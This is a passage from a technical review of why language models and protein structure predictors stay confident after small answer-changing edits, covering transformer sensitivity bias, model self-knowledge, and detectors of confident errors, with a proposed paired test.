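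The best evidence for this explanation is that adding edited examples to the training data helps, even without a new kind of network. It cut the success rate of the search against BERT from 54.7% to 18.9%, and the X-ray verifiers trained on contradicted statements ranked about 90% of matched pairs correctly.

Familiarity with the training data is only part of the explanation. If it were all of it, complexes with many relatives in the training data should be the most resistant to edits, but Masters and colleagues found no correlation between the number of training examples and how sensitive the prediction was. Boltz-2 also seems to have learned more than a list of structures. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) repeatedly altered the steps Boltz-2 uses to generate a structure, to explore the range of shapes to which it assigns high probability. The model produced physically realistic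 changes of shape, but its output was biased towards crystal-like states close to its training data.

### A bias towards functions with low sensitivity

When the training data contain no matched pairs, a model's response to an edited input depends on the model's biases. Most of the models discussed here are transformers or use the same operation, attention, which combines information from different parts of the input through weighted averages. Transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity, meaning that their outputs change little when the input changes slightly.

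The sensitivity of a function at a string of n bits is the number of single-bit changes that would change its output. Its average sensitivity is the average of this number over all n-bit strings. PARITY, which asks whether the number of ones is even, has an average sensitivity of n because flipping any bit changes the output. MAJORITY, which asks whether there are more ones than zeros, has an average sensitivity proportional to √n. FIRST, which returns the first bit, has an average sensitivity of 1.

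*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers with random weights usually compute functions of very low sensitivity. LSTMs, an older type of network for text, did so less often, though the difference was smaller with the usual methods of setting the initial weights.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give a mathematical reason. Attention averages over the input, so changing one of n bits typically shifts the result by only about 1/n. A transformer can magnify this shift through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by

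√(σ² + ε),

where σ² is the variance of the list and ε here is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If σ² is close to zero, the division turns a small difference into a large one. But this requires very precise weights, and a slight change to them removes the effect.

Hahn and Rofin prove that for long inputs, a tiny random change to the weights alters the output by an average squared amount of at least roughly

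(average sensitivity) / 2n,

provided the network is wide compared with its number of layers. This is 1/2 for PARITY, where outputs range from −1 to 1, and it approaches zero for FIRST. A transformer that computes PARITY on long inputs is therefore balanced on a very narrow solution, which ordinary training is unlikely to find and keep.

In an experiment with missing data, they made random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the full set of strings, the learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the gap was larger with less training data. The transformers tended, where they had no data, to give neighbouring inputs the same answer too often, which makes the result especially relevant to matched pairs.

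In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that for long enough inputs, almost every transformer with random weights has some strings on which no single-bit change affects the output. The probability that a Boolean function chosen at random has such a string is only about 63%. In their experiments, the transformers' bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

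This theory doesn't predict that a model will miss one decisive word. FIRST depends entirely on one bit, and transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. Kövér and colleagues' theorem rules this out only for sufficiently long inputs, and they don't say at what length a practical model would fail. The question about school uniforms is more like FIRST than PARITY, because most other small changes to it wouldn't change the right answer.

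A function's average sensitivity can be low even when its sensitivity is high on the inputs that matter most. For example, a function of ten bits that returns "yes" only if all ten are 1 has a sensitivity of 10 on the all-ones string, because flipping any bit changes the answer to "no". Its average sensitivity over all 1,024 strings is only about 0.02. Judging whether a program is correct is somewhat similar, since many different one-character changes can break a working program, while a broken one usually stays broken after such a change. Knowing that a model is biased against functions with high average sensitivity therefore helps little in predicting how it will treat edits to a correct program.

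PARITY becomes easy if the model writes down the result after each bit, because each step then depends on only the previous result and one new bit. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, writing down these results removed the need for precisely balanced weights even with inputs of about 300 bits. If low sensitivity caused the errors on edited puzzles, the theory predicts that reasoning step by step should help a lot. But it didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the puzzles of Yan and colleagues, and it didn't lead the open models to rank vulnerable functions reliably above their patched versions.

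The bias towards low sensitivity is therefore a weak explanation for the language-model failures. It may matter more for protein models, which don't write out their reasoning, but nobody has tested this. The theorems cover long inputs, transformers that read the whole input at once, and functions with a single output. Hahn and Rofin also caution that the bias isn't always beneficial in practice, although *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work in which lower sensitivity was associated with better robustness.

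### How co-folding models represent distances

The architecture of co-folding models may also make physical laws hard for them to learn. *Boltz-1 as a force field* examined this by testing Boltz-1 on predicting the energy of arrangements of atoms, and the model did worse than expected of a model for that task. The paper traced this to the pair bias, a set of numbers the attention mechanism uses to represent how two atoms are related. To learn energies accurately, the model needs a pair bias that encodes the distance between atoms in a suitable form, and Boltz-1's doesn't. A revised encoding and other simple changes significantly improved the results.

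This could help explain why ATP stayed in a blocked pocket with its atoms overlapping those of the protein. The distances are available to the network, but in a form that makes it hard to learn how strongly overlapping atoms repel each other. However, the researchers tested the changes on energies, so it is unclear whether the revised model would move ATP out of the pocket or report lower confidence if it didn't.

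### Absent or unused information

Information about an edit is absent if nothing in the network's input or representation could reveal the edit's effect. It is unused if the representation contains it but the answer and the confidence don't depend on it. A better confidence head could use unused information, but absent information has to come from another source.

Researchers usually look for unused information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representation. If the probe can correctly tell which member of a new matched pair is which, the representation contains something useful. If it can't, the information may be absent or in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the representation along the direction the probe identified and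 check whether the answer or confidence changes too.

| Case | Current evidence | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| KatA modelled as a single chain | Absent: the neighbouring chain was not in the input | Add the other chains and check whether the side chain turns |
| Linux patch that depends on another file | Absent: the reviewer saw only one file | Supply the file and ask again |
| A31P and other measured mutants | Unclear: pLDDT fell slightly, but it also fell for correct predictions | Train a probe to predict the measured change in shape |
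| Pockets with replaced residues | Partly present: some poses responded to the new residues | Train a probe to predict whether the ligand still binds |
| BERT on edited questions | Unclear: further training helped, but may have added the information | Probe the original BERT without retraining it |
| Edited puzzles | Partly present: telling o1 to read literally raised its score from 29.9% to 41.0% | Ask the model to state the changed condition before it answers |
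| Vulnerable functions | Partly present: probes did better than the probability of "yes" | Change what the probe detects and see whether the verdict changes |
| Supplied right and wrong answers | Often absent: the models got only 23.6% of these questions right | Put the missing fact in the prompt and measure confidence again |

The proposed test for drug binding looks feasible. *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026) used Boltz-2's internal representations to predict properties of molecules. Among single models, these representations gave the best average result on 9 of 22 tasks, although Boltz-2 had no separate training on isolated molecules. The tasks did not include proteins with edited binding sites, so the results show only that the representations contain chemical information that a separate predictor can use.

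Rathnasuriya and Yang describe a nearly matched pair of programs that CodeLlama wrote for the same task. One compares every pair of elements in a list, and the other compares only neighbouring elements. The second program fails, but both had similar average token probabilities. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found systematic differences between the model's hidden states for passing and failing programs that token probability did not reflect. This suggests that the hidden states contain some information about correctness that goes unused, although differences in task difficulty could also explain part of the result.

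## What the failures show about a model's self-knowledge

When a model's hidden states contain information about correctness that its confidence score doesn't use, it is unclear whether the model "knows" that it is wrong. Part of the difficulty is that "the model knows what it knows" can stand for three different claims:

- The model can tell which kinds of question it answers well. For example, it is less confident about obscure history than about simple arithmetic.
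- The model can assess the particular answer it gave, and so tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.
- The model can notice that an input differs from a familiar one that it resembles.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) treats good calibration as a sign of self-awareness. By that standard, the old model OPT-6.7B does very well, since its best confidence score has a calibration error of only 0.024. But a score that is the same for every answer can also be well calibrated, so this standard is too weak to support any of the three claims.

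The failures on matched pairs hardly count against the claim that a model knows which kinds of question it answers well. The two questions in a pair usually share a topic and are similarly difficult, so a model that knew only its strong and weak subjects would be equally confident on both. The failures do count against the claim that a model knows whether a particular answer is right, because the same answer is right for one input and wrong for the other. When the original question is familiar, as with famous riddles, the failures are also evidence about whether the model notices the change, but not otherwise.

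### Evidence from 2022

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They asked each model whether its own answers were true and measured the probability it assigned to "True". Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%.

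Researchers trained a confidence head to estimate, before a model answered a question, whether it would get the question right. The model answered each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the head learned to predict about 0.67. On new trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.864. A head trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.606 on a story-completion task, compared with 0.853 when the training included that task.

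The head also responded to changes in the input. It estimated an 18% chance that the model knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and a 78% chance when the input included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Adding the article makes the question easier without changing the right answer, so this result doesn't show how the head would respond to an edit that changes the answer.

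In another, more relevant experiment, they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". If the replaced option had been correct, the model now had to reject all the others. Accuracy fell sharply, calibration got worse, and even the largest model was biased against choosing "none of the above".

These results became the standard evidence for self-knowledge in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several later studies replicated and extended the findings, but that training with human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities.

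### Knowledge of the model or of the question

A model could predict its own success just by recognising hard questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that lower confidence on such questions can make a model more reliable without reflecting any self-knowledge. To address this problem, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different data. On questions that only model A got right, A's average estimate of its own chance of success was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, B's was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model therefore had some information about itself, but the gap between the two models' estimates was only about six percentage points on average.

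Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a special way of knowing one's own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test, under which a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

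Most of the evidence suggests that a model has little or no advantage over other models in predicting whether its own answers are correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict which of their own and each other's answers were right, and each predicted the other's about as well as its own. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several models' hidden states and tested them on questions that one model got right and another got wrong. A model's own hidden states predicted its success about 5% better than another model's did on factual questions, but no better on mathematics.

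In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six test sets. When one model answered yes and another no, the model that answered yes was hardly more likely to do better. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was 0.037, and it disappeared for pairs of models with similar overall accuracy.

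Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting exclude this from self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. For matched pairs, however, solving the problem again is useful because it gives the model another chance to notice the edit.

A model may have more privileged access to how it will behave than to whether its answers are correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. But a model can accurately describe how it will behave without knowing whether its answer is right.

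### Where stated confidence comes from

Stated confidence could be a number that a model computes only when asked, or a restatement of its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested both possibilities, mainly by having Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answer trivia questions. The prompt contains the answer, a line break, instructions to rate confidence, and a final colon, after which the model writes its rating. The model processes text in order, so at the line break it has no information that a request for confidence is coming.

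The researchers changed the model's activations and measured the effect on its stated confidence. The last three tests in the table used a shorter prompt.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Push the line break's activations towards those typical of high or low confidence | Stated confidence rose or fell |
| Replace the answer's activations with averages | Confidence fell to the lowest level |
| Do the same, but restore the original activations at the line break | Confidence partly recovered |
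| Copy the line break's activations from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one | Confidence fell |
| Stop the final colon from using the question and answer | About 10% of ratings changed, the same as in a control test |
| Stop the final colon from using the line break | About 21% of ratings changed |
| Stop the line break from using the answer | About 20% of ratings changed |

The model therefore seems to form much of its confidence just after the answer and retrieve it later. Most ratings stayed the same after each of the last two changes, so the model probably has other ways to produce them too.

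The signal also contains more than token probability. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10%. But stated confidence was still slightly less accurate than the answer's average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The experiments are good evidence that the model evaluates its answer, but not that it evaluates it accurately.

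The same signal may help a model find its mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) asked models to check their answers and then correct them. Activations at the line break predicted which errors a model would detect, even after controlling for stated confidence. Unlike any of the behavioural measures, they also predicted which errors it could correct. This is the strongest evidence here that a model can assess a particular answer. Neither study used matched pairs, so it is unknown whether the signal changes after an edit that the model overlooked when answering.

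### Whether models act on their confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's confidence score influences what it does. They first measured each model's confidence without letting it decline to answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining, and told the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

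GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other alternatives tested. In all four models analysed, stated confidence and token-based confidence each helped to predict whether the model would decline. But declining questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%, so it declined many that it would have got right.

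To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. The model declined to answer 28.2% of the new questions without this change, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

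The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The 67% is hard to interpret because their measure of confidence includes the probability of the option to decline. The model chose whichever option had the highest probability, so the measure partly contains the decision it is meant to explain. Predictions based on confidence measured before the model had that option avoid this problem.

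Models also respond to statements of confidence or doubt that they didn't write themselves. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let reasoning models either answer a question or call a tool for help. Near the end of the model's reasoning, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". Across nine open models and two sets of questions, tool use was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher with the statement of doubt than with the statement of confidence. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

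A model with good self-knowledge would act on the inserted doubt when it couldn't solve the question and ignore it otherwise. In the median case, only 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, two percentage points more than if the changes had fallen on questions at random. The models did have some information about which questions they would fail, since without an inserted sentence they usually asked for help more often on those questions, by a median of 5.6 percentage points. But they made little use of that information when an inserted sentence changed their decisions. Saxena and Upadhyay note that this doesn't test introspection directly, because they supplied the confidence themselves.

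Other decisions don't match the confidence that models state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, a penalty of λ points for a wrong one and nothing for declining. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − λ(1 − c), so a model should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 91%. If the penalty is 100, the threshold is 99%. The models almost never declined to answer, even with extreme penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% when the penalty was 10 or more, but only 26% of its decisions followed the rule. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

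Wang and colleagues also applied the rule to the models' stated confidence after the fact. This raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087. They conclude that the confidence contained useful information that the model had not used. The improvement is weak evidence for this, because all ten models still scored below 0 with the rule, and declining every question would have scored 0.

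These results don't necessarily conflict with GPT-4o's frequent refusals, because the instructions, questions and most of the models were different. Kumaran and colleagues also left out one Llama model because it declined only 4% of the time. Whether a model acts on its confidence seems to depend heavily on how the choice is presented. Acting on confidence can't prevent an error on a matched pair if the confidence stays high after the edit.

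### Noticing something unfamiliar

Language models have internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) strengthened the "unknown" signal in a small Gemma model, which then refused almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal could make the model invent an answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar signal in a newer Gemma model. That model refused to answer questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those with the weakest familiarity signal.

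These signals would miss many answer-changing edits because the new words are familiar too. "Banned" is as ordinary as "worn", and Robert Oppenheimer, from the question BERT got wrong, is famous, so only the combination is unusual. With a well-known riddle, familiarity may even cause the error, since models that were better at reciting the original did worse on the edited version. To notice the edit, a model has to recognise both the original and what has changed. None of these studies looked for an internal signal of that recognition.

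### The argument against self-knowledge

The failures on matched pairs suggest the following argument:

1. After an edit makes its answer wrong, the model keeps both the answer and its confidence.
2. The confidence score is the model's assessment of that answer.
3. A model that could assess its own answers would have lowered its confidence.
4. A model that can't assess its own answers lacks self-knowledge.
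5. Therefore, the model lacks self-knowledge.

**Premise 1** is close to true for some models and edits, but not for models in general. For example, GPT-4 rejected most programs with injected bugs, and most paired tests of recent language models didn't record confidence.

Whether **Premise 2** holds depends on which confidence score is used. BERT's probability comes from the same calculation that selects its answer, so it isn't a separate assessment that could disagree with the answer. Stated confidence is a better candidate for a separate assessment, given the evidence that it comes from an evaluation after the answer. In the experiments on declining to answer questions, stated and token-based confidence from the same model had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, so a failure in one doesn't establish a failure in the other.

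Premise 3 is the weakest, because the same oversight can affect both an answer and a genuine assessment of it. Suppose a student overlooks the word "not" in an exam question, solves the question as she read it, and checks every step. Her confidence comes from a real check of her work, but she can't find the mistake unless she rereads the question.

Let r be the chance that a model has understood the question correctly, and a the chance that its answer is right if it has. If a misunderstanding always leads to a wrong answer, the chance that the answer is right is r × a. If r is 0.8 and a is 0.95, this chance is 0.76. A model whose confidence leaves out r would report 0.95. It would also report 0.95 for an edited question it was certain to misunderstand, even though its chance of being right would be zero.

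The experiments on Gemma suggest how this could happen. The model's stated confidence relied largely on a signal formed just after the answer, and blocking direct access to the question while it wrote its rating made little difference. If the model had already overlooked an edit when the signal formed, the signal could contain the same mistake. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the signal's activations on a matched pair of original and edited questions.

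People can also stay confident when a change to a problem leads them to the wrong answer. *Biased but in Doubt* gave people problems in which a stereotype pointed to one answer and the size of the groups to another. For example, someone chosen at random from 995 nurses and five surgeons is probably a nurse, even if the description fits a surgeon. People got 20% of these problems right, compared with 95% of control problems in which both clues pointed to the same answer. But their confidence was only about 10% lower on the problems with conflicting clues.

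In some experiments in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, people were as confident in wrong answers to trick problems as in right answers to control problems. If premise 3 were true, these people would have no ability to assess their own answers, which is hard to believe. A weaker, more reasonable premise is that a failure to lower confidence is evidence of poor self-assessment on that kind of problem, especially if the model noticed the edit. If a model can state the changed condition correctly and still gives its old answer with 95% confidence, a simple misreading can't explain the failure.

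Premise 4 wrongly generalizes from one kind of self-knowledge to all kinds. A model could fail every matched pair and still correctly predict that it will do better on trivia than on advanced mathematics. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) supports a conclusion between the extremes, finding that models' internal uncertainty partly predicted their decisions, but often less well than outside measures of a question's difficulty did.

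The argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion. The failures support a narrower claim, that high confidence is poor evidence that a model has accounted for a decisive change, whether the model never assessed its answer or made the same mistake when assessing it.

### AlphaFold's confidence head

It is doubtful whether "self-knowledge" applies to AlphaFold. Its confidence head, which produces the pLDDT score, resembles the one that Kadavath and colleagues trained, since both learned from records of how accurate a network's outputs were. But their head predicted whether the model would know an answer, which they describe as a question about the model itself. pLDDT rates a particular output, so it is more like the probability of "True", which they describe as an answer to a question about the world.

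It is hard to say whether a confidence score such as AlphaFold's pLDDT counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lenient definition, under which a self-report should give insight into a model's inner workings and depend on its internal activity at the time. pLDDT depends on internal activity, but it estimates how accurate a prediction is without showing how AlphaFold reached it.

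To pass the stricter test from Song and colleagues, pLDDT would have to be more reliable than anything an outsider could calculate with the same amount of computation. To adapt this test to accuracy, one could train a separate program that uses similar computation on AlphaFold's inputs, predicted structures and past errors, then compare its estimates with pLDDT. Agreement among 25 predictions was a better guide than the confidence scores of co-folding models, but that earlier result doesn't settle the question because making 25 predictions takes more computation than making one.

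pLDDT is more accurately described as a learned error estimate than as "self-knowledge". This description also makes the failure on A31P less puzzling, because the protein is so unlike the training examples that a poor estimate can be explained without appealing to self-knowledge.

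## How to detect the failure and how far it can be repaired

Researchers can test whether a confidence score warns of this failure by comparing the score on matched pairs of inputs whose right answers are known. Users can then judge how far to trust the score in general, but not whether the model's answer to a new input is right. For new inputs, they can use detectors, which calculate a warning from the model's own behaviour, or outside checks, such as running a program. Further training can make the failure less common.

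### A paired test

1. Collect inputs that the model answers correctly. Run each one several times, so that an answer that varies by chance isn't mistaken for a response to the edit.
2. Make the smallest edit that changes the right answer, such as one residue, one operator or one word. Choose it before seeing how the model responds. A search for edits that fool the model, like the one against BERT, finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are.
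3. Confirm the new right answer by a method that doesn't involve the model.
4. As a control, make another version of each original with a meaning-preserving edit of about the same size.
5. Record an answer and a confidence score for all three versions. Use the same prompt each time, since stated confidence depends on how the request is worded.
6. Compare the answers and scores within each pair, not just their averages.

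Let a and c be the model's answer and confidence on the original, and a′ and c′ those on the edited version. Three measures describe the result:

- The share of unchanged answers is the number of pairs with a′ = a, divided by the number of all pairs. Each of these repeated answers is wrong.
- The confidence change is c′ − c. It needs a separate distribution for pairs with an unchanged answer, because confidence can rightly stay high when the new answer is correct.
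- Within-pair ranking accuracy is the share of unchanged-answer pairs in which c is higher than c′, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5.

Suppose a model answers ten original questions and their harmless rewordings correctly, with the results below.

| Pair | Original | Reworded | Edited | Answer to the edited question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Old |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | Old |
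| 3 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Old |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Old |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.55 | Old |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | Old |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | New and right |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | New and right |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | New and right |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.70 | New but wrong |

The model's answer stays the same in six of the ten pairs (60%). In those six, its confidence falls by 0.06 on average, but the median fall is only 0.015 because pair 5 accounts for most of the average. Harmless rewording of the same questions lowers confidence by a median of 0.01, so the model's confidence usually falls little more after an edit that changes the correct answer than after one that doesn't.

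Confidence is higher on the original in four of the six pairs and tied in one, which gives a ranking accuracy of 4.5/6, or 0.75. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because confidence is also higher on the original than on the harmless rewording in four of the six cases. A user who accepted every answer with confidence above 0.8 would accept five of the six repeated wrong answers.

Ten pairs can show the arithmetic but are too few to judge a model. When six out of ten answers are unchanged, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of unchanged answers runs from 26% to 88%. With 60 out of 100, it runs from about 50% to 70%.

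The same data allow a simple consistency check. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that is 90% confident that an actor was born in 1980 and also 90% confident that he was born in 1990. These probabilities add up to 1.8, although at most one date can be right. Similarly, if the same answer can't be right both before and after an edit, the model's confidence in that answer should add up to no more than 1 over the two questions. In pair 1 it adds up to 1.90. This check requires only knowing that the edit reverses the correct answer, not which answer is correct.

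Real models sometimes do better than the one in the table. *Caliper* (2026) tested five open models on questions about cause and effect, before and after a perturbation. On its questions about the effects of an intervention, confidence fell two to five times as far when the model went from right to wrong as when it stayed right. For Qwen2.5-14B, the falls were 0.135 and 0.025. The larger fall was therefore a real sign of error, but a fall of 0.135 would still leave a score of 0.95 at about 0.82. The comparison also groups questions by whether the model was right, and doesn't separate out the cases where it repeated its old answer.

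### Confirming that the right answer changed

For a protein, the best confirmation is a measured structure of both the wild type and the mutant, with several wild-type structures to show the normal variation. Stability measurements answer a different question, which is whether the protein still folds. In the simplest model, where each copy of a protein is either folded or unfolded, the folded share is

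1 / (1 + e^(−ΔG/RT)),

where ΔG is the energy needed to unfold the protein and RT is about 0.6 kcal/mol at room temperature. If the wild type has a ΔG of 3 kcal/mol, a mutation that costs 1 kcal/mol leaves about 97% of copies folded, while one that costs 4 kcal/mol leaves about 16%. A tester therefore needs the protein's original stability as well as the change, ΔΔG, to decide whether "it folds" has become false.

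For code, running both versions on a test suite can confirm that an edit changed what the program does, but only if there are enough tests. If a bug changes the output for 5% of inputs, 20 randomly chosen tests will all miss it 36% of the time, and 100 tests will all miss it 0.6% of the time. The control, a rewrite meant to preserve the program's behavior, also needs enough tests, because it may pass a few and still behave differently. For short programs and logical formulas, a solver can sometimes prove that two versions are equivalent. Solvers can also calculate the new answer to an edited mathematics problem and check that it is the only one.

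For ordinary questions, at least two people should label the edited version without seeing the model's answer, and the tester should drop any question they disagree on. The labelers also have to agree on what the question means. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the treatment named in medical questions with an invented word, another medical term, a non-medical term or a toxic substance. The probabilities that four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave their chosen answers hardly changed across these versions, and the median stayed above 0.9.

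Whether this is the same failure depends on the task. The old answer may still be right for an invented treatment if the model has to report what the supplied evidence supports, but the answer should usually change if the model has to say what would help a patient. Models chose "uncertain" only modestly more often after the replacements. The increase was larger for medical and toxic terms than for non-medical ones, even though non-medical terms make the least sense as treatments.

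### Why repeated sampling can miss the failure

A popular way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question many times and measure how much its answers vary. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, H is 0.69. If all ten mean the same, H is 0, which counts as full confidence.

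A model that ignores an edit to a question gives the old answer every time. Repeated sampling measures whether the model's answers agree with each other, so it can miss an error that the model makes consistently. If the model's answer probabilities are the same for the original and edited questions, no statistic based on repeated samples can distinguish the two questions, however many samples there are.

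Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied this kind of error on unedited questions about trivia and science. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They compared how well several detectors separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied across samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

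| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Errors that varied |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy does badly on these errors almost by definition, because an error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree. Its entropy is then close to the lowest possible, and right answers can hardly score much lower. The other rows are more informative. Token probability and the probability of "True" need no repeated samples, yet they also did much worse on these errors. The probe did best, but Tan and colleagues had to train it on labelled answers.

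Larger models still seem to have this problem. As model size increased from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

### Disturbing the model's internals

Other detectors disturb the network's internal calculation and check whether the answer changes. They assume that a well-supported answer is more stable than a mistaken one. These detectors have the same weakness as sampling. If an edit barely changes the model's internal representation, the disturbance has almost the same effect for the original and edited inputs. It can reveal the failure only if part of the network responds to the edit and the disturbance lets that part change the output.

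Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, disturb the attention heads, parallel units that each collect information from different parts of the input. Their method, ASMI, switches off a random 15% or so of the heads in one layer, recalculates the probabilities for the model's answer, and repeats this 40 times. It then measures the disagreement between the results:

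MI = H(average of the 40 distributions) − average of the 40 values of H.

Suppose there are only two versions of the network, and one gives "bedroom" a probability of 1 while the other gives "garden" a probability of 1. Their average distribution gives each word a probability of 0.5, so its entropy is 0.69. Each version's own entropy is 0, so MI is 0.69. If both versions instead split their probability evenly between the two words, MI is 0 because their distributions are the same. MI is also 0 if both give "bedroom" a probability of 1, even when the right answer is "garden". The full method also discounts disagreement between near-synonyms, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

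Kim and colleagues tested whether ASMI could find errors among the answers that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was most confident about. They used ASMI to reject the most fragile half of these answers, then repeated the test using the entropy of the model's ordinary output instead.

| Questions | Error rate among confident answers | After rejecting half by ASMI | After rejecting half by entropy |
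|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA (short stories) | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA (passages) | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA (no text supplied) | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

ASMI therefore helped when the answer was in a supplied text but not when the model had to recall it. It also rejects many right answers. Out of 100 confident answers on BabiQA, 16 are wrong, and using ASMI to reject 50 of the 100 removes about 13 wrong answers and about 37 right ones. Adding ASMI to a general rule for accepting answers at all levels of confidence made no overall difference.

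Some BabiQA errors resemble the failure on matched pairs. In one, most of the disturbed networks repeated the confident wrong answer, "bedroom", but a minority gave the right one, "garden". The decisive information was available in part of the network, but the ordinary output didn't show it.

ASMI could not separate right answers from wrong ones for Llama-2-7B on BabiQA, because switching off heads barely changed the model's output and MI was near zero for both. Kim and colleagues suggest first measuring how strongly a model responds to the disturbance, which can be done without knowing the right answers. They base this suggestion on one case that they examined afterwards, so it needs testing on other models.

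Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, disturb the model's final hidden state instead. For each token of the answer, they find the direction d that lowers the token's probability fastest and move the hidden state h along it in five steps:

hₛ = h + εₛd, with εₛ = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

A trained classifier then predicts whether the answer is right from measurements such as how large a step it takes to change the most likely token. On three versions of the MMLU exam, calibration error was about 55% lower than for the strongest earlier method, and AUROC was 6 percentage points higher. These are good results on ordinary questions, but every measurement starts from the final hidden state, so an edit can't affect the score if no trace of it remains in that state.

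Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in One Round*, look for stability without adding a disturbance. They assume that a model's hidden states follow a smooth path from token to token when it is confident and an irregular one when it is uncertain. Commercial models don't expose their hidden states, so the researchers run the question and answer through a separate small BERT network and summarise the path of that network's hidden states in 70 numbers.

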